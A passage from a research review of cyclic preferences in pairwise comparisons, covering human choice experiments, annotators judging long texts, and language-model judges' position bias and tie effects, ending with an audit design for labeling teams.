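Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, found that people compare item by item even when the options differ only in a total. They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and paid them for identifying which sequence had the higher average. Every condition used the same numbers but paired them differently. In one condition, each number appeared next to one of similar size. In the others, the researchers shifted one sequence, so that one sequence typically had a modestly larger number in most pairs and the other had a much larger number in one or two.

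Participants answered correctly 74 percent of the time when the paired numbers were similar, but only 52 to 53 percent in the other conditions, barely better than guessing. Working out each sequence's average separately cannot explain the difference, because someone who did that would do equally well with every pairing. Preferences for one attribute over another cannot explain it either, because every number counted equally toward the payment.

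This does not mean that all of these people would have cyclic preferences. Mezzadri and Woodford fitted several models to each person's choices:

- **Curved differences:** For roughly 55 to 60 percent of participants, the best model raised each gap to a power before adding it. The squared and square-root gaps used earlier to illustrate cycles have this form.
- **Noisier comparisons:** For about 30 to 40 percent, the best model added the gaps in the ordinary way, but with more random error when the gaps were large or pointed in different directions. People who choose like this make mistakes but do not have systematic cycles.
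- **Selective integration:** The model that Tsetsos and colleagues proposed was the best fit for nobody.

The researchers also tested models that combined curved differences with variable noise, and these fit most participants best. Both research groups therefore found that people compare item by item, but the groups disagree about how people weigh the differences. Mezzadri and Woodford measured accuracy rather than cycles, so their experiment supports one step in the explanation of cycles but doesn't show how often cycles occur. In both studies, the information disappeared within seconds, whereas an annotator can reread a response.

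### Feelings and deliberation

In five experiments with electronic gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio, Lee and colleagues found that people who followed their feelings chose more consistently than people who thought carefully. Participants first studied the name, picture and description of each product, and then chose from every pair once. Ten products form 120 triples, and eight form 56. The table gives the average number of cyclic triples per person in four of the experiments.

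| Conditions | Participants | Triples | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or names | 534 | 120 | 2.7 with pictures, 4.6 with names |
| Pictures, names or both | 75 | 56 | 0.4 with pictures, 1.4 with names, 1.2 with both |
| Color or black-and-white pictures | 88 | 120 | 1.1 with color, 2.2 with black and white |
| Remembering ten digits or three while choosing | 40 | 56 | 0.7 with ten digits, 1.9 with three |

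The researchers argue that pictures, especially color ones, evoke more feeling than names do, and that remembering a ten-digit number leaves less capacity to deliberate. In the remaining experiment, they asked 208 people to describe either two or ten occasions when trusting their feelings had led to the right decision. Ten occasions are hard to recall, which should reduce people's trust in their feelings. Those who then chose between product names averaged 6.3 cycles after recalling ten occasions and 3.7 after recalling two. With pictures, the averages were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3.

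Several conditions cut the number of cycles by half or more, but cycles were rare in every condition. Even the highest average was only about 5 percent of triples, compared with 25 percent for random choice. The first experiment, with 534 people, gave a very clear result. The evidence from the memory experiment is weaker, because it had only 20 people per condition and a p-value of 0.05.

Lee and colleagues were interested in random inconsistency, and each person judged each pair only once, so we can't tell from the results whether any of the cycles were systematic. Stronger preferences could also explain the results. If a color picture makes someone like one gadget much more and another much less, there are fewer near-ties and so fewer accidental cycles. The average ranking of the products did not differ significantly between conditions, but individual preferences may still have differed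 in strength.

Son (2005), in *Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity*, reports a similar pattern from four experiments on product choice. Participants were more transitive when they:

- thought of three people who would like each product, rather than three of its features;
- considered why they would buy it, rather than how they would use it;
- chose products for the distant future, rather than the near future;
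- had first done an unrelated task that directed their attention to a whole pattern, rather than its details.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it adds little evidence. The third result also has other possible explanations, since people may want different things from a product they will use much later.

This doesn't mean that annotators should judge long responses by instinct. An annotator who always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle, but the labels would be useless for training a model to be accurate. Lee and colleagues' products had no correct ranking, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the more consistent choices were better.

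### Missing information

Cycles can also arise when people know different things about different options. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, found that people give more weight to attributes they can compare across all options than to attributes with missing values, and that this can often lead to intransitive preferences.

For example, suppose an annotator can judge only two attributes of each response:

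| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Unknown | 5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | Unknown |
| C | Unknown | 5 | 7 |

Each pair shares only one attribute. If the annotator relies on it, they prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for completeness, and C to A for clarity. Something similar could happen with long responses if the annotator can check only some of the claims. Filling in the missing scores would remove this cause, but an annotator could still produce cycles by comparing attribute by attribute in other ways.

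### Which conditions have the best support

The evidence is strongest for the choice of options, where several research groups have found large effects. The evidence for most of the other conditions comes from a single research project or experiment.

| Condition | Effect on cycles | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Options with particular trade-offs between attributes | More | Good: Tversky with gambles and selected students judging applicants; Butler and Pogrebna with other gambles |
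| Information grouped by attribute | More | Fairly good: three experiments, including a preregistered replication, but apparently one research project |
| Pictures instead of names | Fewer | Moderate: three experiments by Lee and colleagues, which do not separate error from systematic cycles |
| Color pictures, trust in feelings, or a memory task | Fewer | Weak: one experiment each, by the same researchers |
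| Attention to the whole product | Fewer | Weak: one set of experiments by Son, without effect sizes |
| Different information missing for each option | More | Limited: one paper, by Kivetz and Simonson |
| Three attributes instead of two | Possibly more | Very weak: pilot studies that also differed in other ways |

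## People comparing long texts

No published study appears to have asked one person to compare all three pairs among three long model responses and then counted the cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but tested only language models for cycles. Most of the human comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. These scores don't show which reader chose which comment, so they can't reveal a cycle in one person's preferences.

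Other collections have similar gaps. Yan (2022), in *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, describes over 10,000 crowd preferences between search passages. The method was designed to find the best passage in as few comparisons as possible, so most triples are missing at least one comparison. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that researchers have no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The nearest evidence comes from people who compared web pages or exam scripts, and from annotators who judged the same long responses twice.

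### Search results

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, came closest to a direct test. They studied whether people find it easier to compare two web pages than to grade each one separately. Six Microsoft employees with experience in judging search results looked at pages for 51 queries, such as "soda pop and oral hygiene", with about 12 pages per query. When comparing pages, the assessor picked the more relevant one and could not call a tie. The same assessor also compared the other pages for that query, so the researchers could check complete triples of pages within one person's judgments.

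On average, over 99 percent of triples were transitive, and no assessor fell below 98 percent. Someone choosing at random would reach 75 percent.

Comparing was also faster than grading. A preference took a median of 2.9 seconds, while a grade on a five-point scale took 6.3. Preferences were faster partly because assessors already knew one of the pages, but they still took only 3.9 seconds when a page was new. Assessors also agreed with one another more often when comparing. When one assessor preferred a page, another preferred the same page about 76 percent of the time. Agreement was about 66 percent when the researchers inferred preferences from the grades and broke ties at random.

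The agreement figures help explain why cycles were rare. Two assessors picked opposite pages in about 21 percent of comparisons. If they shared one ranking and each made independent errors with probability e, they would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e) and each would produce cycles at half that rate, so about 10 percent of each assessor's triples would be cyclic. The actual figure was below 1 percent. Errors that occur mainly on near-ties would produce fewer cycles, but the gap is large. Most disagreements probably came from assessors who had different but consistent ideas of what a query meant. Many of the queries, such as "binghamton", were vague.

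Assessors spent three seconds on each choice, so they weren't reading closely. The guidelines mentioned trust in the site and how easy it was to find the relevant content, but assessors could often see at a glance that one page was off topic. If they judged every pair on relevance alone, only errors could produce cycles.

The procedure may also have helped. The preferred page stayed on screen and was compared with the next page, until there were no pages left to compare it with. Cycles were still possible, but the assessor did not have to form a new impression of the preferred page for each comparison. Once an assessor marked a page "Bad", it never came up again, so they could not contradict that judgment.

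This is strong evidence that trained people can make many quick choices with almost no cycles, but much weaker evidence about an annotator who spends several minutes deciding whether a small factual error outweighs a clearer explanation.

### Crowd workers and ties

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the test with workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each, which gives 220 triples per query. In one version, workers had to choose the more relevant document, while in the other they could also call the two documents equivalent. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote.

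The share of transitive triples fell from 96 percent without a tie option to 75 percent with one. Part of the drop occurs because a tie option creates more ways to be inconsistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) counts 27 possible combinations of answers when ties are allowed, of which 13 are transitive. Random answers would therefore be transitive 48 percent of the time with ties, compared with 75 percent without them.

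The table groups the triples from the version with a tie option by number of ties. The last column assumes that all three answers are equally likely.

| Ties in the triple | Share of triples | Transitive | Transitive by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 98% | 75% |
| One | 49% | 90% | 50% |
| Two or three | 30% | 32% | 14% |

About four-fifths of the failures came from triples with at least two ties. In these, the crowd judged A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but found A and C different. That breaks the formal definition of transitivity for ties, but it isn't a cycle. People whose underlying ranking is A, B, C will answer this way if the gaps between neighbors are too small to notice but the gap between A and C is large enough. Among triples with no ties, only 2 percent were cycles.

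The version without a tie option had a cycle rate of 4 percent. It should have produced many cycles if the crowd had often settled such close pairs by a second attribute, as in the threshold rule.

Even so, these figures don't measure how often one worker's preferences are cyclic. Different workers judged different pairs, so a cycle may reflect disagreement among them, and majority voting may hide one worker's errors. Hui and Berberich did not analyze individual workers because there were too few triples in which one person had judged all three pairs.

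Amidei proposes using triples to check whether an annotator is consistent without asking the same question twice. The proposal is theoretical and comes with no data. Amidei also warns that the check works best for a narrow criterion such as grammar. An annotator who judges "overall quality" may decide one pair on grammar and the next on fluency, and Amidei does not regard the resulting cycle as a true failure of consistency. This warning applies directly to comparisons of model responses.

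### Examiners comparing pupils' work

Schools and exam boards have used paired comparisons of long texts for years, under the name comparative judgement. Judges compare pupils' scripts, and a statistical model turns their choices into one score per script. Published studies tend to report how reliable the combined scores are, which reveals little about any one judge. The scores can be very reliable even when one judge's choices form cycles, if other judges do not share those cycles. There seems to be no available count of how often individual judges' choices form cycles.

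Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten experienced examiners for 30 to 40 minutes each as they judged exam scripts and thought aloud. The scripts came from a physical education exam that English pupils take at about 16, with 60 marks spread over short and medium-length questions. The examiners saw four scripts at a time and ranked them from best to worst.

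The exam board wanted quick, holistic judgments and told the judges not to re-mark the scripts. Three of the ten judges re-marked them anyway, adding up the marks for each script. Only one judged purely holistically, skimming the scripts and sampling some questions. The other six mixed the two approaches. Nine of the ten assessed every or nearly every question in each script.

A judge who totals the marks is using whole-response evaluation, which rules out systematic cycles. But these judges knew from the exam's mark scheme how much each question was worth, whereas an annotator usually has to decide how to weigh a gap in clarity against a gap in accuracy.

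Nine judges compared scripts with each other as they went, rather than relying only on separate totals, and six returned to earlier scripts before settling the order. One, who was unsure which script should be second and which third, said, "I look at the six marker", meaning a question worth six marks. Using one question to separate two close scripts is sensible, but it can produce a cycle, for example if a judge does this whenever two totals are within three marks of each other.

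| Script | Total | Six-mark question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 |
| B | 42 | 4 |
| C | 44 | 2 |

A beats B and B beats C on the six-mark question, but C beats A on the total. So even an annotator who carefully scores each response as a whole could have cyclic preferences if they use one attribute to decide between responses with close scores.

One remark doesn't show that examiners often do this. They also ranked four scripts at once, so no cycle could have appeared in the results. The study is most useful as a warning about instructions, because these experts knew what the exam board wanted and most of them still did something else.

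### Judging the same pair twice

Even an annotator whose preferences are perfectly consistent will produce some cycles through random error. The number to expect depends on how often people give the same verdict when they compare the same two long responses again, and two recent studies found very different rates.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, discussed in the first section, ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. When they judged 75 pairs again after three days, they chose the same side 68 percent of the time. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked published researchers to compare long, cited answers to questions about scientific literature. The researchers voted again on 400 pairs at least two weeks later and gave the same verdict 94 percent of the time.

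The table shows the error rates and cycle rates that these figures imply if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair.

| Comparisons | Same verdict | Implied error rate | Cycles from error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal queries, slight preferences (29) | 59% | 29% | 21% |
| Personal queries, strong preferences (46) | 74% | 15% | 13% |
| Personal queries, all (75) | 68% | 20% | 16% |
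| Scientific questions (400) | 94% | 3% | 3% |

The 16 percent figure is probably too high because of how the first study handled ties. All 75 repeated pairs had originally received a preference, but participants could answer "about the same" in the repeat session. The researchers counted a judgment as consistent only if the person preferred the same response both times, so moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" would have counted as inconsistent. Across the whole study, 18 percent of usable judgments were ties. If ties were equally common in the repeat session, about 13 of the 24 changed verdicts were ties, and people switched sides in only 17 percent of the remaining comparisons. Errors alone would then make 8 or 9 percent of triples cyclic.

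The sample is also small, so sampling error alone means the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 79 percent. The range is wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others.

The scientists waited longer between sessions, so the time between sessions cannot explain why they were more consistent. They had an hour of training, and their expertise in the subject may have given them firmer grounds for a choice. Zhao and colleagues also converted every answer to plain text, so formatting could not affect the scientists' choices. The participants in the other study were asked which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers had picked pairs in which personal information made a large difference. How much personal information an answer should use is a matter of taste, and people may not have a settled view. Some of the scientists may also have recognized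 the answers and remembered their votes, in which case the 94 percent figure would overstate their consistency.

Among the scientists, a second expert agreed with the first in 82 percent of cases, while experts who voted twice on the same case agreed with themselves in 94 percent. As with the search assessors, many disagreements between people therefore reflect lasting differences in judgment, which would not cause cycles in one person's preferences.

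These studies make it hard to interpret cycles when an annotator labels each pair only once. If 10 percent of an annotator's triples were cyclic, that would be about the rate expected from error for the personal queries, but three times the rate expected for the scientific questions. We would need that annotator's own repeat rate to know which comparison is appropriate.

Repeat rates can also make a simple model seem to capture more of people's behavior than it does. The memory study trained a model that adds up weighted features of each comparison. It predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences, which the researchers note is close to the 73.9 percent rate at which people repeated them. But either of a person's two verdicts can be an error, so the verdicts agree with each other less often than each agrees with the person's settled preference. An error rate of 15 percent would produce roughly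 the observed repeat rate, yet a model that knew every settled preference would be right 85 percent of the time. The remaining 12 points could come from individual taste, from features that the model measures badly, or from people weighting features differently from pair to pair, which could produce cycles.

### Different scores for the same content

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotation responses do not express real preferences. They looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale, using PRISM, where people score model responses, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of 683 PRISM cases and 36 percent of 673 PluriHarms cases.

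The second figure overstates the problem. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, so a gap between the scores was appropriate. In the other three pairs, where the prompts had the same meaning, 29 percent of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. In 57 percent of these cases, they judged that the person had no real preference. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32 percent, they judged that the person had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed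 balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common either problem is in the dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues call the inconsistency systematic because it leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. "Systematic" means something different in "systematic cycle". These annotators scored prompts rather than choosing between responses, and scores can't form a cycle because they always give an order, with ties at most.

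The study does support the idea that a person's standards can change between judgments. Whether this leads to random cycles or systematic ones depends on what triggers the change. If the annotator values balance on Monday and directness on Tuesday, repeated comparisons will give varying results. But the trigger could also be the other response in the pair. A neutral answer could look evasive next to a blunt response and balanced next to a one-sided one. The annotator's standard would then shift in the same way whenever that pair appeared, and any cycle this caused would tend to recur. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using scores for single responses.

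### What length changes

The longer two responses are, the harder it is to estimate their accuracy and completeness. The annotator's estimates then vary more from one reading to the next, and this random error makes random cycles more likely. The annotator also has more reason to follow the threshold rule, which makes systematic cycles more likely. The added random error makes the systematic cycles harder to detect.

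People can reduce the work by skimming and relying on features they can see quickly. In the memory study, the number of headings and relative length had the most weight in predicting strong preferences, ahead of any feature related to the use of personal information. The scientists in SciArena also tended to prefer longer answers, although length had only a little over half the influence it has in Chatbot Arena. Among the nine features that Jahan and colleagues measured, coherence and completeness best predicted which long answer people preferred, while factual accuracy had little weight. They used automated tools to measure these features, so the low weight may partly reflect how hard it is for software to measure accuracy.

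Skimming probably causes more random cycles, because an annotator who reads different paragraphs each time will make more random errors. But it probably causes fewer systematic cycles if the annotator judges mostly by one visible feature.

Longer responses also make annotation sessions longer. Amidei, drawing on Klaus Krippendorff's work, mentions carelessness, distraction and a tendency to relax standards when tired. If an annotator stops checking facts halfway through the afternoon, the labels will shift from reflecting accuracy to reflecting style. Cycles caused by this shift should become rarer if the annotator judges all three pairs close together. None of the studies here measured how much such shifts contribute to cycles.

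Two long responses also often contain different kinds of content. One may include a worked example and the other a warning about side effects, so the annotator has no second example or warning to compare. If people then rely on whatever the responses have in common, systematic cycles become more likely, as in Kivetz and Simonson's work on missing information. But annotators may instead form an overall impression of each response, which prevents systematic cycles. This is plausible because most of the examiners assessed each script in full before ranking it. However, their scripts all answered a fixed list of questions, so they rarely faced content with no counterpart.

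Seeing two responses side by side can also change how good each one seems. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic finding by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score. This reversal suggests that people don't simply assign each option a fixed value, though it isn't a cycle because it mixes choices with scores.

A long response can even give the annotator information about the response it is compared with. Suppose an annotator doesn't check every claim but investigates when two responses contradict each other. Each of these three responses contains one error.

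| Response | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Not mentioned | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Not mentioned |
| C | Not mentioned | Right | Wrong |

When the annotator compares A with B, the responses contradict each other on the first claim, so the annotator looks it up and picks B. The annotator then compares B with C, finds B's error on the second claim, and picks C. Comparing C with A, the annotator finds C's error on the third claim and picks A. The annotator therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, despite investigating every contradiction and never misreading anything.

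This cycle is systematic, because the same contradictions appear whenever the annotator judges the same pairs again without remembering the earlier comparisons. Unlike cycles that come from weighing attributes, it depends on the annotator not knowing about every error. An annotator who checked every claim would find one error in each response. One who remembered A's error from the first comparison would see the last comparison differently, because they would know of an error in both responses.

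## Language models as judges

Model judges are language models used in place of human annotators. A developer can have one compare every pair in a triple, in both orders, as often as needed, so model judges provide counts of cycles on long responses, which are scarce for human annotators. These counts help explain how cycles arise, but a model's judgments can form cycles for reasons that a person's would not.

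### Three responses to the same prompt

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles in a judge's preferences among three responses to the same prompt. They took the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and had a judge compare three models' responses. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models. The judge saw each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each response.

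They chose the three models in each triple by their win rates against a fixed reference model, so that some triples had large quality gaps and others had small ones. In their main analysis, they counted an average probability between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. The table shows the results with and without that rule.

| Win rates of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties |
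|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

Only the columns without ties are cycle rates. The other columns also include triples with inconsistent ties, like those crowd workers produced. In the columns without ties, GPT-4-Turbo had cycles in fewer than 3 percent of triples, even when the three models it compared were almost equally good.

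GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles more often when the responses were closer in quality. Both random error and comparing responses attribute by attribute would produce this trend, so we can't infer the cause from it.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the weaker judge is more intransitive, and Pokharel and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding across studies of model judges. In these data, the finding depends on counting ties. When ties are excluded, GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four sets. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly tell good responses from bad ones and relied on fixed biases, such as favoring longer responses. A judge that applies the same bias to every pair ranks responses consistently, though not by quality.

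### The effect of order

Model judges often favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This position bias can produce cycles even when the judge has no circular preference. If the order is random for each pair, a judge that always picks the response shown first will pick each response half the time, and a quarter of its triples will be cyclic.

When comparing responses from the three closest models, GPT-4-Turbo favored the same response in both orders in only about 60 percent of comparisons. All three of its verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped on only 217 of the 805 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much worse. Position affected at least one of its three comparisons on over 96 percent of prompts. Averaging the two orders turned many of its verdicts into ties, which explains its high rates in the columns that count ties.

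Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, because some cycles remain on prompts where swapping the order of the responses changes none of the verdicts. They propose that the judge may apply criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are similar. But there is little evidence for this. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, it produced 23 cycles, and only one was on the 217 prompts where no verdict changed with the order.

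Showing each pair in both orders helps a judge with moderate bias. Compared with showing each pair in one random order, it cut GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive triples, including those with inconsistent ties, by 17 to 44 percent. The reduction was smallest for the closest models.

### Reasoning, checklists and ties

The same study varied the instructions while keeping the responses and the judge fixed. In one version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. In another, it received a checklist of yes-or-no questions that it had generated beforehand about the prompt. These are the results for the three closest models, without the tie rule.

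| Instructions | Prompts with all three verdicts unaffected by order | Cycles on those prompts | Cycles on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 301 | 1 | 46 |
| Reasoning with checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |

Written reasoning made individual verdicts more stable but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. One kind of consistency can therefore improve while another declines, and a developer who checks only whether verdicts stay the same when the responses are swapped would miss the decline.

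Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. This would fit the idea that a judge who has to justify each verdict looks for whichever attribute best separates the two responses, and finds a different one for each pair. However, 46 of the 47 cycles included a verdict that changed with the order of the responses, so they aren't good evidence of settled circular preferences. The five cycles with both reasoning and a checklist that held up in either order are more suggestive, but too few to support a conclusion.

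The checklist alone did not reduce cycles. The researchers suggest it may have been too coarse to separate similar responses. It also left the judge to decide how much each question should count, and uneven weighting produces cycles in Tversky's model.

Allowing the judge to declare a tie raised the number of intransitive triples from 47 to 92 with reasoning, and from 52 to 139 with reasoning and a checklist. Allowing ties also raised the number among crowd workers, mostly by adding inconsistent ties rather than cycles.

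Cycles are possible in all of these formats, but not when the judge scores each response separately. Xu and colleagues warn that turning such scores into comparisons may introduce new kinds of intransitivity, but this can happen only if the judge rescores a response for each comparison.

Scoring each response separately rules out cycles, but that consistency doesn't make the scores accurate, and they may be less dependable than pairwise comparisons. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites earlier work in which different language models agreed more closely when they compared survey answers in pairs than when they rated each answer from 0 to 10.

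### Every pair among eighty texts

Denney and DiGiuseppe also used a much newer judge, JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers randomly chose 80 short explanations written by survey respondents about how interest rates go up or down, and had JEV pick the more knowledgeable one in every possible pair.

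Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8 percent) were cyclic. A set of 80 texts can have at most 21,320 cyclic triples, so JEV produced about 3 percent of the maximum. Kendall's coefficient of consistence, described earlier, was 0.97.

JEV's errors are enough to explain a rate this low. When the researchers repeated 493 requests without changes, JEV picked the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, that 1.4 percent reversal rate would make 0.7 percent of triples cyclic, almost exactly what they observed.

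Changing the order of the two texts affected the judgments more than repeating the comparison did. Swapping the texts changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs. These changes were not spread evenly; if they had been, over 4 percent of triples would have been cyclic.

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Pairs | Winner changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 50–70% | 2,984 | 11.5% |
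| 70–85% | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 85–95% | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 95% | 12,103 | 0% |

The probability could be below 50 percent because JEV could also judge the texts equal. Over four-fifths of the changes came from the pairs in the first row. Most triples drawn from 80 random texts contain at most one such pair, so few are cyclic.

The paper also compares JEV with other judges on a larger dataset, in which each text was compared with only about twenty others. Among triples with all three pairs present, JEV was transitive 98.18 percent of the time, against a published range of 95.95 to 99.06 percent. That range comes from *Scaling Open-ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons* (DiGiuseppe and Flynn, 2026) and describes six language models, so it doesn't measure how often people are transitive. Human raters in that study judged some of the same texts to check the models' accuracy, supplying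 460 judgments, with 20 pairs per rater.

JEV's results are also a poor guide to long responses, because each explanation was only a few sentences long and the judge had one criterion, knowledge, rather than several to trade off. This resembles the search-page experiment, where assessors' judgments of relevance also contained very few cycles.

### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones?

Two studies from 2026 argue that noise around a single ranking cannot explain model judges' inconsistencies. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) decide which of two households should get housing first and which of two emergency patients needed care more urgently. They compared the results with a Bradley–Terry model in which the cases are evenly spaced along a scale.

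In that model, the share of cyclic triples falls roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of cases. Nearly all cycles come from cases close together in the ranking, and the number of such close triples grows in proportion to n, while the total number of triples grows in proportion to n³. But the observed share stayed roughly constant as cases were added. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the language models' errors do not depend on the distance between cases in the way the formula assumes.

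Their method can't support that conclusion. To vary the number of cases, they drew random subsets of one fixed pool, so every triple in the pool was equally likely to appear in a subset of a given size. The expected share of cycles is therefore the same at every size for any judge, even one that follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the theoretical model, new cases extend the scale and the gaps between neighbors stay the same, but drawing 50 patients from a pool of 500 makes those gaps about ten times as large as in the full pool.

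*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers a better test and a specific alternative. It proposes that a model contains several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from many people with different values, and that each answer draws on one of those rankings, much as a human annotator might apply different standards to different comparisons.

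They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings of the instructions and both orders. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. The researchers simulated how large the violations would be if each choice depended only on the gap between two items on a single ranking, plus noise. The actual violations were larger, and remained larger when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

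This is good evidence against a single ranking with simple noise, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur. Choices can violate the rule and still fit a ranking, as in the first section's 60 percent example. JEV, for example, satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98 percent of triples but the strong form in only 80 percent.

Some of the violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

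Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings. In most cases it predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for traffic dilemmas and isotopes. The rankings sometimes reflected confusion about a fact rather than a difference in values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

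Several rankings can't fully explain the violations, however. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced only one ranking, yet the violations were still too large for one ranking with simple noise. For example, Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking in the traffic dilemmas but still showed clear violations. The cause could be errors that are correlated across comparisons, as the researchers acknowledge, or comparing options attribute by attribute, which they mention but did not test.

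The idea that a model switches between rankings has another problem. Birnbaum's method for separating changing standards from true cycles relies on choices made within one session, and a model that answers each comparison in a separate request has no session. Its several rankings are a way of describing its choice rates, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge when they describe the models as behaving "as if" they had such rankings. Those rates often can't distinguish changing standards from true cycles.

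### What may apply to people

Findings that follow from the structure of the task are the most likely to carry over from model judges to human annotators. Responses of similar quality should produce more cycles with any judge who makes errors, and allowing ties added inconsistencies for both crowd workers and models. The effect of written reasoning is less certain, but developers could easily test it by asking some annotators to write their justification before the verdict and others to write it afterwards.

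These rates should not be applied to human annotators. JEV gave the same verdict on identical requests more often than people did in either of the two studies where they judged long responses twice. Random error is therefore a larger source of cycles for many annotators than it was for JEV. Position bias may be a smaller source, because an annotator can go back and forth between two responses, but none of these studies measured position bias in people.

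Xu and colleagues suggest that human biases may make people's preferences intransitive too, but they collected no human judgments on their triples, so this is a conjecture. Chawla and colleagues do include human choices, and they use their model to find three rankings in the traffic dilemmas, which account for 59, 26 and 15 percent of comparisons. But those choices came from many people, who may have disagreed with one another.

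Models also don't get tired, so fatigue can't change their standards as it can people's. But in these experiments they did not remember earlier comparisons, which could make them more prone than people to the cycle described earlier, in which each comparison exposes a different error.

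## Keeping pairwise labels: testing for cycles and training on them

Developers who want to keep collecting pairwise labels can test whether their annotators have systematic cycles and choose a training method that works despite the cycles that remain. The test needs data that ordinary labeling does not produce, since one person must judge all three pairs in each set of three responses more than once.

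### An audit a labeling team could run

The team picks prompts with three responses each and gives all three pairs in a triple to the same annotator. A random sample of triples shows how common cycles are in ordinary work. A second sample, of responses with similar overall quality but different strengths, shows whether cycles occur where they are most likely. The rest of the design removes other explanations:

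- **Repetition:** The annotator judges every pair again after a delay of a week or more, without seeing the earlier verdicts.
- **Sides:** The team randomizes which response appears on the left in the first round and swaps the sides in the second. With the same layout in both rounds, any cycles caused by always picking the left response would repeat and look systematic. With the sides swapped, none would.
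- **Order:** The team shuffles the pairs and puts other prompts between them, so that the annotator is less likely to answer from memory.
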